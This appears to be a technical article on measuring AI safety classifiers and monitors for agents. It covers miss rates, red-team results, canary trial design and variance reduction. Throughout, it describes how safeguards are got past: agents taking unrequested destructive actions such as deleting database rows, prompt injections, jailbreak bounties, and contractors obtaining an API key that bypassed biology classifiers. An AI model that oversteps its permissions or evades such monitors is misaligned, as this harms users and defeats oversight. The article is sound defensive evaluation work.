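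Apollo retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

If the old version misses 120 of 1,000 attacks and the new version behaves as it did on the held-out set, the new version catches 60 of those 120 but misses about 18 of the 880 that the old version caught. It therefore catches about 42 more attacks overall and misses about 78, or 7.8%, which is close to the reported 7%.

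A 2% loss cancels nearly a third of the gains in this example because it applies to the much larger group of attacks that the old version caught. The team should read the lost cases before release, because 18 serious losses could outweigh 60 minor gains.

The held-out result is better evidence of general improvement than the fall from 12% to 7%, because that fall includes attacks Anthropic had seen. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, so we can't calculate a confidence interval. It also doesn't report whether the stronger version blocked more harmless actions. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to expose weaknesses.

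The pilot also raised a question about scoring. Apollo Research asks whether a monitor should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or later, when it runs or publishes the result. Suppose an agent writes a dangerous script and the classifier blocks it only when the agent tries to run it. The classifier gets one miss and one catch if the team scores each action separately, but just one catch if the team scores the attack as a whole. The team should choose a scoring method before the test, because the choice could favour one classifier.

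### Different miss rates for the same product

In an evaluation that Anthropic published in March 2026, auto mode's classifier had a false positive rate of 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. The 95% confidence intervals for the two miss rates, about 9% to 30% and 4% to 7%, don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

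The synthetic set covered only data theft, whereas the real cases came from agents that overstepped while trying to help. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up proposed code changes without authorising it to overwrite the project's history. The synthetic cases probably contain less of this ambiguity. If Anthropic had used only the synthetic set, it would have reported a miss rate a third as high.

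The 17% might be too low. Anthropic used the 52 cases to tune the first stage and to compare designs for what the classifier should see. A design chosen because it did well on a test set tends to do worse on new cases.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks deliberately worded to leave the limits of the user's permission unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. The classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it checked and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Sending planted cases directly to the classifier would not have revealed that these file edits bypass it.

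| Test of auto mode in 2026 | Test cases | Share of dangerous cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| March, synthetic | 1,000 attempts to steal data | 5.7% |
| March, real | 52 dangerous actions | 17% |
| April, ambiguous tasks | 253 actions, including harmless ones | 81% |
| August, tester study | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| August, Apollo's attacks | Synthetic attacks in real sessions | 12%, then 7% |

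Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's to the different workload and don't see it as a contradiction. Anthropic also changed auto mode during the year, and the table can't show whether it improved. The figure fell from 17% in March to 11% in August, but the second test may have been easier. To measure progress, a team has to run the old and new versions on the same cases.

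OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode, Auto-review, uses a separate agent to approve or deny actions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, tested its safety on synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions. Auto-review caught 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. This doesn't show that it is better than auto mode, because auto mode's rate of 83% was measured on Anthropic's real cases.

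The result can also depend on which categories a team includes. Auto-review caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, in which planted instructions hijack the agent, across three types of attack. Adding categories such as data tampering and destructive deletions lowered the figure to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that most of the extra misses were attacks that Auto-review rated too minor to block, and that the researchers often agreed. If the cases weren't serious enough to block, the team had mislabelled them, and the lower figure understates recall.

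### Red-team counts are rare events too

A red team searches for new attacks, which a fixed set of planted cases can't do. But successful attacks on a strong classifier are rare, so comparing classifiers by red teaming has the same statistical problem as comparing them on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four versions of Constitutional Classifiers. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

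| System | Model protected | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

The exchange classifier judges each answer together with the request, whereas the previous generation judged them separately. Its vulnerability rate was less than half that of the previous generation. The paper doesn't test whether this difference is statistically significant, but it reports the counts needed to do so.

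There were 15 vulnerabilities across the two systems, and the exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%. If the systems were equally vulnerable, each vulnerability would have a 24.5% chance of being in the exchange classifier. The chance of finding two or fewer there is

p = 0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25

Two equally vulnerable systems would produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the previous generation's rate to the exchange classifier's runs from 0.5 to 19. The researchers would have needed nearly two million queries against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving of the rate with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

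Even this calculation is too optimistic, because red-team queries, like live attacks, are not independent of each other. Counting participants or distinct lines of attack would be more realistic but would leave an even smaller sample.

The query counts also depend partly on the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, to exclude people using the programme for other purposes. A classifier that refused more often could put more users above that threshold, which would increase its query count and lower its apparent rate of vulnerabilities.

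The two systems also protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this affected the comparison much, because earlier work had found that robustness depended mainly on the classifier. For the two later systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, provided practice questions and changed the rewards to favour attacks that worked on more questions. These changes could have made red-teamers more effective, but could also have discouraged them from submitting partial successes.

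Finding no successful attacks doesn't show that none exist. In the bounty programme, no single attack on the two-stage cascade got answers to all eight questions that were nearly as detailed as an unprotected model's. But experts outside the programme found attacks that worked across the questions, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Anthropic reports another zero from tests by the company Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. The rule of three would put the true success rate below about 0.4% if the attempts were independent, but they were 72 scenarios, each repeated 10 times. Treating each scenario as one observation raises the limit to about 4%. Even without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or less than one in 720, so the test could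 show almost nothing about whether the classifier helped.

Red-team results are more useful if both classifiers score every attack, which allows a paired comparison. The attacks should not all be developed against the old classifier, because replaying them would favour the new one. Live traffic probably has the same bias. The team could split the red team's time equally between the two classifiers and report results separately for attacks developed against each.

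## Designing the canary, a trial on part of the traffic

In a canary, the new classifier acts on a small share of live traffic while the old one handles the rest. By this stage, the team already has its best evidence on recall from shadow runs and planted cases. The canary adds evidence on how users and attackers react when the new classifier blocks them, and provides the first live figures for guardrail metrics such as appeals and retries.

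Software companies mostly use canaries to catch faults. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a broken release fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports that the navigation app Waze expects canaries to prevent a quarter of its incidents. Faults like these produce errors in the logs, but a harmful exchange that the classifier misses looks like any other. A safety team therefore needs a larger or longer trial, and it has to consider how much harm the trial could let through.

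### Exchanges, sessions, accounts or organisations

The team first has to choose what to assign at random. Assigning each exchange separately produces well-matched groups, but it lets an attacker retry a blocked request until the other classifier handles it. In the example service's shadow run, 25 of the 100 harmful exchanges got past at least one of the two classifiers, while the old one missed 20. Persistent attackers could therefore get more harmful exchanges through during the trial than they could against either classifier alone.

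Assigning whole sessions keeps each conversation under one classifier, but an attacker can start a new conversation to try to reach the other classifier. Assigning accounts prevents this for anyone with a single account. It also lets the team link an appeal or a cancelled subscription to the classifier that caused it. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a 14-day test of anti-abuse measures on a social network that assigned accounts, with about 800,000 in each group.

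Business customers are harder to divide because employees of one company often share software and instructions, so a block that affects one of them can change what the others send. Assigning whole organisations avoids this, but there are fewer organisations than users, and their sizes vary widely. If one customer sends 5% of all traffic, adding it to a 10% canary would raise the canary's share to nearly 15%.

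A reasonable default is to assign individuals by account and business customers by organisation. If the team calculates each account's group from its ID and a secret key, the account stays in the same group throughout, and attackers can't work out which IDs get which classifier.

### A random control group

The control group should run at the same time as the canary. Google warns against comparing a service before and after a change, because time is one of the biggest sources of variation. A classifier released on a Monday might flag more than its predecessor did over the weekend just because people use the service differently at weekends. If the main model or its instructions change during the trial, they should change for both groups at once.

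The groups also have to be assigned at random, and a comparison of Claude Code sessions shows what can go wrong otherwise. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm from an action the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

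Auto mode was not yet the default, so the people who used it may have differed from those who kept manual approval. Those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. But auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption, so its sessions may have contained more actions that could go wrong.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. In this invented example, they match Anthropic's, but auto mode is more dangerous:

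| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unintended harm | 63 (6.3%) | 96 (2.4%) |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.096% |

Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions or the share its pipeline flagged in each mode, so we can't tell whether anything like this happened. It could have avoided the problem by choosing at random which accounts got auto mode as their default and sampling from all their sessions. Accounts that switched back to manual approval would have to stay in their original group, since removing them would make the groups different again.

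### How long the trial takes

Suppose the team wants to show that the new classifier halves misses across all traffic, from 20 a day to 10. Assume for now that reviewers find every miss.

The usual method takes the total number of misses as given and asks how many of them fell in the canary. If the canary has a share f of the traffic and the classifiers are equally good, each miss has a chance p₀ = f of being there. If the new classifier misses half as many, the canary produces 10f misses a day and the control group 20(1 − f), so the chance becomes

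p₁ = 10f ÷ [10f + 20(1 − f)] = f ÷ (2 − f)

The trial is now a test of whether a coin lands heads with probability p₀ or p₁. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of misses needed is approximately

[1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

| Canary share | p₀ | p₁ | Misses needed | Misses per day, both groups | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
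| 50% | 50% | 33.3% | 68 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 5.3% | 270 | 19 | 14 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 2,600 | 19.9 | 130 |

These figures are approximate because the formula replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve. With 68 misses, an exact test would have slightly less than 80% power.

A small canary takes so long because its traffic includes few harmful exchanges that the old classifier would have missed. In both smaller trials, the canary would need to run until it had received about 26 of them, which takes about 1.3 days divided by the canary's share of traffic.

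Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide for users of an open-source deployment tool, recommends comparing the canary with a fresh copy of the old version that starts at the same time and gets the same amount of traffic. This makes sense for latency and crashes, since newly started servers can behave differently. But when measuring misses, it leaves most of the traffic unused. Comparing a 10% canary with a 10% control group would take about 23 days, instead of 14 if the other 90% were the control.

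Repeated attacks make every trial longer. If misses came in batches of four near-identical exchanges from the same attacker, the team would need about four times as many misses, and the 10% canary would take eight weeks.

Assuming that reviewers find every miss is also very generous. If the team labelled 10,000 random exchanges a day, the 4.5-day trial would take more than 12 years. The team can do much better if both classifiers keep scoring all traffic but only one acts in each group. Labelling the disagreements would then reveal about 15 of the old classifier's 20 misses and 5 of the new one's 10, in proportion to each group's share of traffic. However, this mostly repeats the shadow run with more noise, and the misses that the classifiers share stay hidden. The canary should therefore check the shadow run's estimate of recall, not replace it. For much rarer harms, no canary of a practical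 length could provide that check.

### The harm a trial lets through

A small canary exposes few people to the untested classifier, but if the new classifier is better, everyone in the control group has weaker protection than they could have had. The table compares this loss of protection across trials that run until they have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, again assuming that reviewers find every miss.

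| Canary share | Days to detect half as many misses | Avoidable misses in the control group | Days to detect twice as many misses | Extra misses in the canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 | 23 | 2.3 | 23 |
| 10% | 14 | 130 | 5.7 | 11 |
| 1% | 130 | 1,300 | 50 | 10 |

Reducing the canary from 10% to 1% of traffic hardly lowers the harm from a worse classifier, because the trial takes about nine times as long to detect that it is worse. If the new classifier is better, the smaller canary leads to ten times as many avoidable misses.

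A small canary is much safer if the new classifier fails completely. On the example service, a classifier that caught nothing would let through an extra 80 harmful exchanges a day if it handled all traffic. In three hours, it would let through about five extra with a 50% canary and 0.1 with a 1% canary.

Medical researchers usually justify assigning treatments at random by saying that nobody yet knows which is better. A safety team can rarely say this about every category of harm. If the shadow run shows that the new classifier catches more harm overall but less of one severe kind, the team shouldn't let the new classifier act alone on that kind of harm, even for 1% of users.

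Consent is harder to obtain than in a medical trial, because the victim of a weapon or a fraud may never have used the service. Random assignment at least spreads the risk. Starting with free accounts or one country would concentrate the risk on people chosen for convenience, and a team would learn little about everyone else. The team could also exclude users at special risk, such as minors, from the early steps.

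### Ramp steps and rollback

Teams usually increase the canary's share in steps. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) tests a schedule of 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, with hourly checks that reverse the release if a metric gets significantly worse. The statistical test has to allow for this repeated checking. In 2015, LinkedIn's staff used more than 300 different sequences of steps, and experiments averaged four steps each. *SQR* (2018) takes this variety as evidence that letting each experimenter choose is inefficient, and proposes common rules for balancing speed, quality and risk.

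A schedule for the example service might have three steps:

| Canary share | Minimum time | What the team looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 day | Crashes, delays, missing flags, and flags that don't lead to blocks |
| 10% | 2 weeks | Appeals, retries, false blocks in each group of users, and attackers' reactions |
| 50% | 1 week | Smaller changes in the same measures, and signs that the recall advantage has shrunk |

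The first step can detect only large effects. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* gives a fivefold rise in crashes and an extra 200 milliseconds of delay as examples of what a 1% canary can detect. Flag rates on the example service are an exception. On the first day of a 1% canary, the new classifier would flag about 51 exchanges where the old one would have flagged about 101, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. The later steps last for whole weeks so that each day of the week counts equally.

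Before the canary starts, the team should write down what will trigger a rollback. Some triggers can be automatic. In a 1% canary, the new classifier should flag about six exchanges in three hours of average traffic. A classifier working as expected would flag none in that time only about 0.2% of the time, so if the new one flags none, the system can restore the old classifier without waiting for anyone to investigate.

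In a 10% canary, reviewers would find a harmful exchange that the new classifier missed and the old one would have caught about once every two days, even though the new classifier is better overall. So it makes more sense to roll back only if one of these misses is above a stated severity, or if there are many more of them than the shadow run predicted.

Comparing the canary with the control group can also hide a fault that affects both. If the two classifiers share servers and the new one overloads them, both might start timing out, and the groups would look equally bad. Google therefore recommends fixed limits as well as comparisons.

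The rollback needs to be tested too. The old classifier has to stay ready to take over all of the canary's traffic, and switching off the new one must never leave users without a classifier.

### When attackers cross between groups

An A/B test normally assumes that the treatment of one group doesn't affect the other. Statisticians call a failure of this assumption interference. For example, *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) found biased results in simple A/B tests of advertising auctions, where advertisers bid differently depending on the mix of versions in the test.

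Attackers can cause interference between the groups by retrying a blocked request from another account, if the new classifier blocked the first account and the second is in the control group. An attacker with five accounts has a 94% chance of having accounts in both groups of a 50/50 trial, and a 41% chance with a 10% canary. Attackers also share methods, so those in the control group can learn about a weakness that someone found in the canary.

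Suppose each half of a 50/50 trial starts with 50 harmful exchanges a day. The old classifier misses 10 of its 50 and the new one misses 5. Attackers then move 20 exchanges a day from the canary to the control group, where they succeed more often. If each classifier's recall stays the same, the old one now misses 14 of 70 and the new one misses 3 of 30. The new classifier appears to prevent nearly four-fifths of misses, but it prevents only half. After full release, the extra benefit would disappear because there would be no control group to move to.

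Comparing catches would have the opposite bias and make the new classifier look worse, as in the earlier example of splitting users. If both classifiers score all traffic, the team can detect attackers moving between groups by comparing each group's rate of confirmed harm. Random assignment should make the two rates similar at the start, and they should stay similar unless attackers move.

The team can reduce interference, but each method has a cost:

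| Remedy | How it helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Put linked accounts in the same group, using payment details or devices | Stops attackers switching between accounts the team can link | Needs more personal data, and wrong links put strangers together |
| Leave out accounts that people open after the trial starts | Stops attackers opening accounts until one lands in the weaker group | Tells the team nothing about new accounts, which may produce much of the abuse |
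| Count each attack under the group of the attacker's first account | Keeps later movement from changing the comparison | Works only if the team can link the accounts |
| Switch the whole service between classifiers on randomly chosen days | Leaves no second group to move to | Exposes everyone on the new classifier's days, and attackers can wait for the other one |

Stronger identity checks make the first remedy more effective. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that rotating between accounts already requires time and verified payment methods, and that creating many accounts can itself look suspicious. But stricter checks inconvenience honest users, and introducing them during a trial would change the traffic the team is trying to measure.

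Attackers partly respond to the new classifier itself, which the shadow run couldn't measure. In a two-week canary on 10% of traffic, the shadow run's daily split of 15 catches to 5 would become a total of about 21 to 7. If the canary instead produced 7 to 21 while the control group kept its original ratio, attackers would probably be adapting to the new classifier's weaknesses. Part of the shift could also come from the acting classifier cutting answers short.

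Attackers can adapt to a new classifier quickly. *Predictive Response Optimization* describes a warning that suspected bots had to acknowledge before continuing. Some abusive traffic resumed almost immediately, which suggested that its operators had already learned to get past the warning. A small canary may still understate how much attackers will adapt, because most of them won't encounter the new classifier before full release and have little reason to study it until then.

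### Blocking on either flag

A team can avoid weakening protection for the canary traffic by blocking an exchange if either classifier flags it. On the example service, this rule would catch 95 harmful exchanges a day across all traffic, compared with 80 for the old classifier alone. It would also produce 12,000 false blocks a day instead of 10,000. A 10% canary would therefore add about 200 false blocks a day.

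The disadvantage is that the trial no longer tests what the team plans to release. Users in the canary would get about 1,200 false blocks a day, compared with 500 under the new classifier alone. The team would therefore learn little from their appeals and retries about whether users notice the improvement. Attackers would also still face the old classifier, so they couldn't exploit the weaknesses that only the new one has.

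One compromise is to start by blocking anything that either classifier flags, then use only the new classifier for less serious harms. For severe harms, the team can keep blocking anything that either one flags until it makes its final decision.

### Letting a random share of flagged items through

Payment companies have used the opposite approach, letting through a random share of the payments their model would block. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* explains why Stripe does this with suspected fraud. A blocked payment has no outcome, so Stripe can't check whether it was fraudulent, which is the selective-labels problem. Blocked payments are also missing from the data used to train the next model, which can make that model worse.

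In Manapat's example, the model scores a million payments and would block the 100,000 with scores above 50. The company instead lets a random 5% of those through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each represents 20 payments, so the model would have caught about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds had scores below 50. The model's estimated recall is therefore

80,000 ÷ (80,000 + 10,000) ≈ 89%

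A better version lets more payments through near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few at the highest scores, perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000. The company then weights the payments as in score-weighted sampling. Manapat suggests treating the cost as a budget, such as $10,000 a month of fraud that the company deliberately allows.

A safety team could do the same with flagged exchanges. On the example service, letting through 5% of the exchanges the old classifier flags would release about 504 a day, including four harmful ones. Over a month, the company would knowingly give about 120 harmful answers that it could have blocked.

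This may be acceptable for spam or mild insults, but it is unacceptable for severe harms such as help with biological weapons. A fraudulent payment has a known cost that the company can repay, whereas a serious attack can't be reversed and may have no upper limit on its damage. The people it harms may have no connection to the company. Manapat allows 60 days for payment disputes to arrive, but nobody files a dispute when a chatbot helps with a weapon. The outcome may therefore never become known, which removes much of the reason for letting the exchange through.

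Attackers could also exploit the policy. If each blocked request had an independent 5% chance of going through, 20 attempts would give an attacker a 64% chance of at least one success. Fixing the result for each account would make retrying useless, but the classifier would then block nothing from one account in 20. A higher rate near the threshold would favour attackers who had learned to disguise their requests just well enough to lower the score.

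The team also needs this method less than Stripe does, because it can replay blocked requests offline without sending the answers to users.

### Checking that the classifier is running

The simplest check on a canary's setup is to compare the group sizes with the planned split. *Predictive Response Optimization* reports 803,813 accounts in one group and 803,753 in the other. If each account had an equal chance of joining either group, differences of more than a thousand would be common, so a difference of 60 is no cause for concern.

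The check can reveal faults too small to see on a chart. A 10% canary drawn from a million accounts should contain 100,000, with a typical chance error of 300. A count of 98,500 is low by five times that error, so something is almost certainly removing accounts from the canary. For example, the new classifier might crash on long conversations before the system logs them. The missing accounts would then be the ones most likely to show a problem.

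A traffic-split check covers only traffic that enters the experiment. Requests may also reach the main model through a mobile app, a cloud partner, an internal tool or an agent, and any of these routes might bypass the classifier. The team can write a test request that the classifier must flag, send it through every route, perhaps once an hour, and confirm that the system blocks it and logs the flag.

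The team should also compare the number of answers the main model generates with the number the classifier scores. If the example service generates 10 million answers in a day and logs 9.95 million scores, 50,000 exchanges have gone unscreened. The count of generated answers has to come from the main model's records, because the classifier's logs can't include exchanges that never reached it.

### Anthropic's contractor traffic

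Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed a large gap of this kind. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers didn't run on traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, often without checks that could stop even a less sophisticated attacker.

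The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It disabled both the classifiers and the logging of their flags, so exchanges that should have been flagged never reached a reviewer (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

Either of two simple checks would probably have revealed this, but comparing two classifiers would not have, since neither would have acted on the traffic. A test case planted on the contractor platform would have gone through unblocked on any day of the eleven months. An alert for routes with no flags could also have worked. The platforms handled about 400,000 exchanges a day, which would normally produce about 200 flags at the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues later measured in production.

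Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written during the period. According to The Next Web, it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-team transcripts, and found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

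The review is reassuring about the 62 transcripts that staff read in full, but less so about the red-team transcripts. Finding nothing concerning in 30 of the roughly 378 red-team transcripts is consistent with up to about 35 concerning ones in that group. Red-teaming would also have been a good cover for misuse, and Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have been hired as a red-teamer at one of its vendors. The result also depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed, which the team would have to measure separately.

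Anthropic worried mainly that it might have other gaps like this one. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees and suggests that someone who gets past the classifiers may well have used a route that avoids them rather than a jailbreak. Such a route had already existed on the same platforms. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the blocking biology classifiers.

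A team could not have found that route with planted cases, because it can only send them through routes it knows about. It might have found the route by comparing the number of answers from the main model with the number of scores from the classifier, provided it counted every use of the model. Anthropic has since said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, and that its offline monitoring now covers most internal use of agents.

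## Reducing noise in the live comparison

Even when every route runs the right classifier, a canary may be too noisy to show whether people retry or leave less often. Blocks are a tiny part of most users' experience, and users differ so much from one another that chance differences between the groups can hide the classifier's effect. The team can remove some of this noise without collecting more traffic. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the 5% level takes

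observations per group ≈ 16 × variance ÷ δ²

so halving the variance halves the traffic the team needs.

### CUPED

Some people retry often whichever classifier they get. If the canary happens to contain more of them, its retry rate will be higher even if the new classifier changes nothing. CUPED (controlled experiments using pre-experiment data) corrects for this by subtracting the difference that earlier behaviour predicts. *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method and tested it on Microsoft's Bing search engine.

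Let ΔY be the difference in retry rates between the canary and the control group during the trial, and ΔX the difference between the same accounts before it. The adjusted difference is

ΔY − θ × ΔX

Random assignment makes ΔX, the difference between the groups before the trial, zero on average, so subtracting θΔX adds no bias for any fixed θ. Suppose canary accounts retried 5.2% of their exchanges before the trial and 5.1% during it, while the control group stayed at 5.0%. The raw difference during the trial is +0.1 points. With θ = 0.7, the adjusted difference is 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = −0.04 points, so the new classifier now appears to reduce retries slightly.

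The variance of the adjusted difference is

Var(ΔY) + θ² × Var(ΔX) − 2θ × Cov(ΔY, ΔX)

This is lowest when θ = Cov(ΔY, ΔX) ÷ Var(ΔX). Substituting that value gives

Var(ΔY) × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between an account's behaviour before and during the trial.

*On the Limits of Regression Adjustment* (Ting and Hung, 2023) proves that feeding more data about each account into a machine-learning model can reduce the variance only so far. If the trial period is no easier to predict than the period just before it, even the best possible predictor leaves at least 1 − ρ of the variance.

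| ρ | Variance left by CUPED | Least that any pre-trial data could leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 51% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 91% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 90% |

Seasonal behaviour can break the assumption. For example, a student's use during last year's exams may predict their use during this year's exams better than it predicts their use in the weeks before.

CUPED removed about half the variance on Bing. *Machine Learning for Variance Reduction in Online Experiments* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested a machine-learning version on 48 common Facebook metrics. The machine-learning version removed over 70% of the variance, leaving about 19% less variance than simple CUPED. The reductions were smaller on Airbnb, where bookings are infrequent and hard to predict from a user's past. *Variance Reduction Using In-Experiment Data* (Deng, Du and colleagues, 2023) found that simple CUPED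 removed only about 5% of the variance in whether a user booked, and a machine-learning version removed about 15%.

Retries and abandoned sessions are probably more like the Facebook metrics, because they are common and people have habits. Rare harms are even harder to predict than bookings. Suppose a share p of accounts produces a harmful exchange in any month, and a share q of those accounts does so again the next month. The correlation between the two months is

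ρ = (q − p) ÷ (1 − p)

When p is tiny, ρ is almost equal to the repeat rate q. If one in ten of these accounts offends again, ρ is about 0.1 and CUPED removes about 1% of the variance. Removing half the variance would require a repeat rate of about 70%, which is unlikely if the company bans the attackers it catches and they return under new accounts with no history. The team also lacks a reliable record of earlier misses.

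Even a good risk score removes little noise when harm is rare. Suppose one account in 100,000 produces a harmful exchange in a month, and a score places half of these accounts in the riskiest 1%. Accounts in that group are 50 times as risky as average, but only one in 2,000 will produce a harmful exchange. Using the score in CUPED would remove about 0.02% of the variance, although the same score would be very useful for choosing what to label. Medical trials have a similar limit. *More efficient and inclusive time-to-event trials with covariate adjustment* found in simulations that the benefit of adjusting for patients' characteristics depends strongly on how many patients have the event.

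Adjustment can also make a result noisier if the team uses one θ for both groups and the new classifier affects some users much more than others. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing*, report that this version more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of experiments at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. A regression proposed by Lin avoids the problem in large samples by letting earlier behaviour have a different slope in each group:

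Y = β₀ + δT + β₁(X − X̄) + β₂T(X − X̄) + error

Here T is 1 in the canary and 0 in the control group, X̄ is the average of X over both groups, and δ is the effect of the new classifier. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the usual standard errors can be wrong, and produce too many false alarms, when a trial first selects some users and then randomises only among those. A team does this when it compares a 10% canary with a 10% control group.

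The adjustment can also use data collected during the trial, an extension of CUPED that Deng, Hagar and colleagues (2023) describe in *From Augmentation to Decomposition*. Such data often predict the outcome better than data from before the trial, according to Lin and Crespo (2026) in *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data*. But the team can only use data that the choice of classifier can't affect. If it adjusted retries for the number of appeals during the trial, for example, it would subtract part of the effect it wanted to measure, because the classifier changes appeals too.

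### Triggered analysis

Exchanges that both classifiers treat the same way meet that requirement. On the example service, the two classifiers disagree on 9,020 of the 10 million exchanges a day, and what users do after the other exchanges mostly adds noise. Triggered analysis compares the groups only on exchanges where the treatment could have made a difference. *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) shows that for simple totals this is equivalent to CUPED with the untriggered data as X and θ = 1.

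Take the exchanges that only the old classifier flags, which are 0.07% of traffic. The control group's users get a block and the canary's users get an answer. Suppose users retry 35% of the time when blocked and 5% of the time when not. Over all traffic, the difference in retry rates is 0.07% × 30 = 0.021 percentage points. A yes-or-no outcome with rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), so detecting this difference takes

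16 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.00021² ≈ 17 million exchanges per group

Among triggered exchanges, the difference is the full 30 points and the average retry rate is 20%:

16 × 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 0.30² ≈ 28 triggered exchanges per group

About 41,000 exchanges would contain that many. If each group received a million exchanges a day, the comparison over all traffic would take 17 days and the triggered comparison would take about an hour. The team should still run it for longer, because one hour isn't typical of a week and several of the 28 exchanges could come from the same account.

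The 2,015 exchanges a day that only the new classifier flags need a separate comparison, because here the canary's users are the ones who get blocked. In the comparison over all traffic, the two effects partly cancel, which shrinks the difference to 0.015 points and raises the traffic needed to about 34 million exchanges per group.

The team multiplies the triggered effect by the trigger rate to report the effect on the whole service. The retailer Wayfair tested AI summaries of product reviews and found an effect of 0.20% among the 34% of customers who encountered them, or about 0.07% across all customers. This shortcut can fail for averages of per-user rates. In Deng and Hu's example, a change saves one user 100 milliseconds in one of two sessions and another user 20 milliseconds in one of ten. The true savings per session are 50 and 2 milliseconds, an average of 26. Multiplying the average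 triggered saving (60) by the average trigger rate (30%) gives only 18. A team could make the same mistake if the people the classifier blocks most often also react most strongly to each block.

### When triggering is valid

Both classifiers have to score both groups, because the team can't otherwise tell which exchanges in one group would have gone differently in the other. This roughly doubles the computation needed for classification. Das, Lee and Sinha reduced similar computation at Amazon by running the second model on only a sample of each product's page views, to estimate how often the two models differed for that product (*Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity*, 2024). The method cut the standard error by 36%, but it would work less well for classifiers that disagree on fewer than one exchange in 1,000, because most accounts' samples would contain no disagreements.

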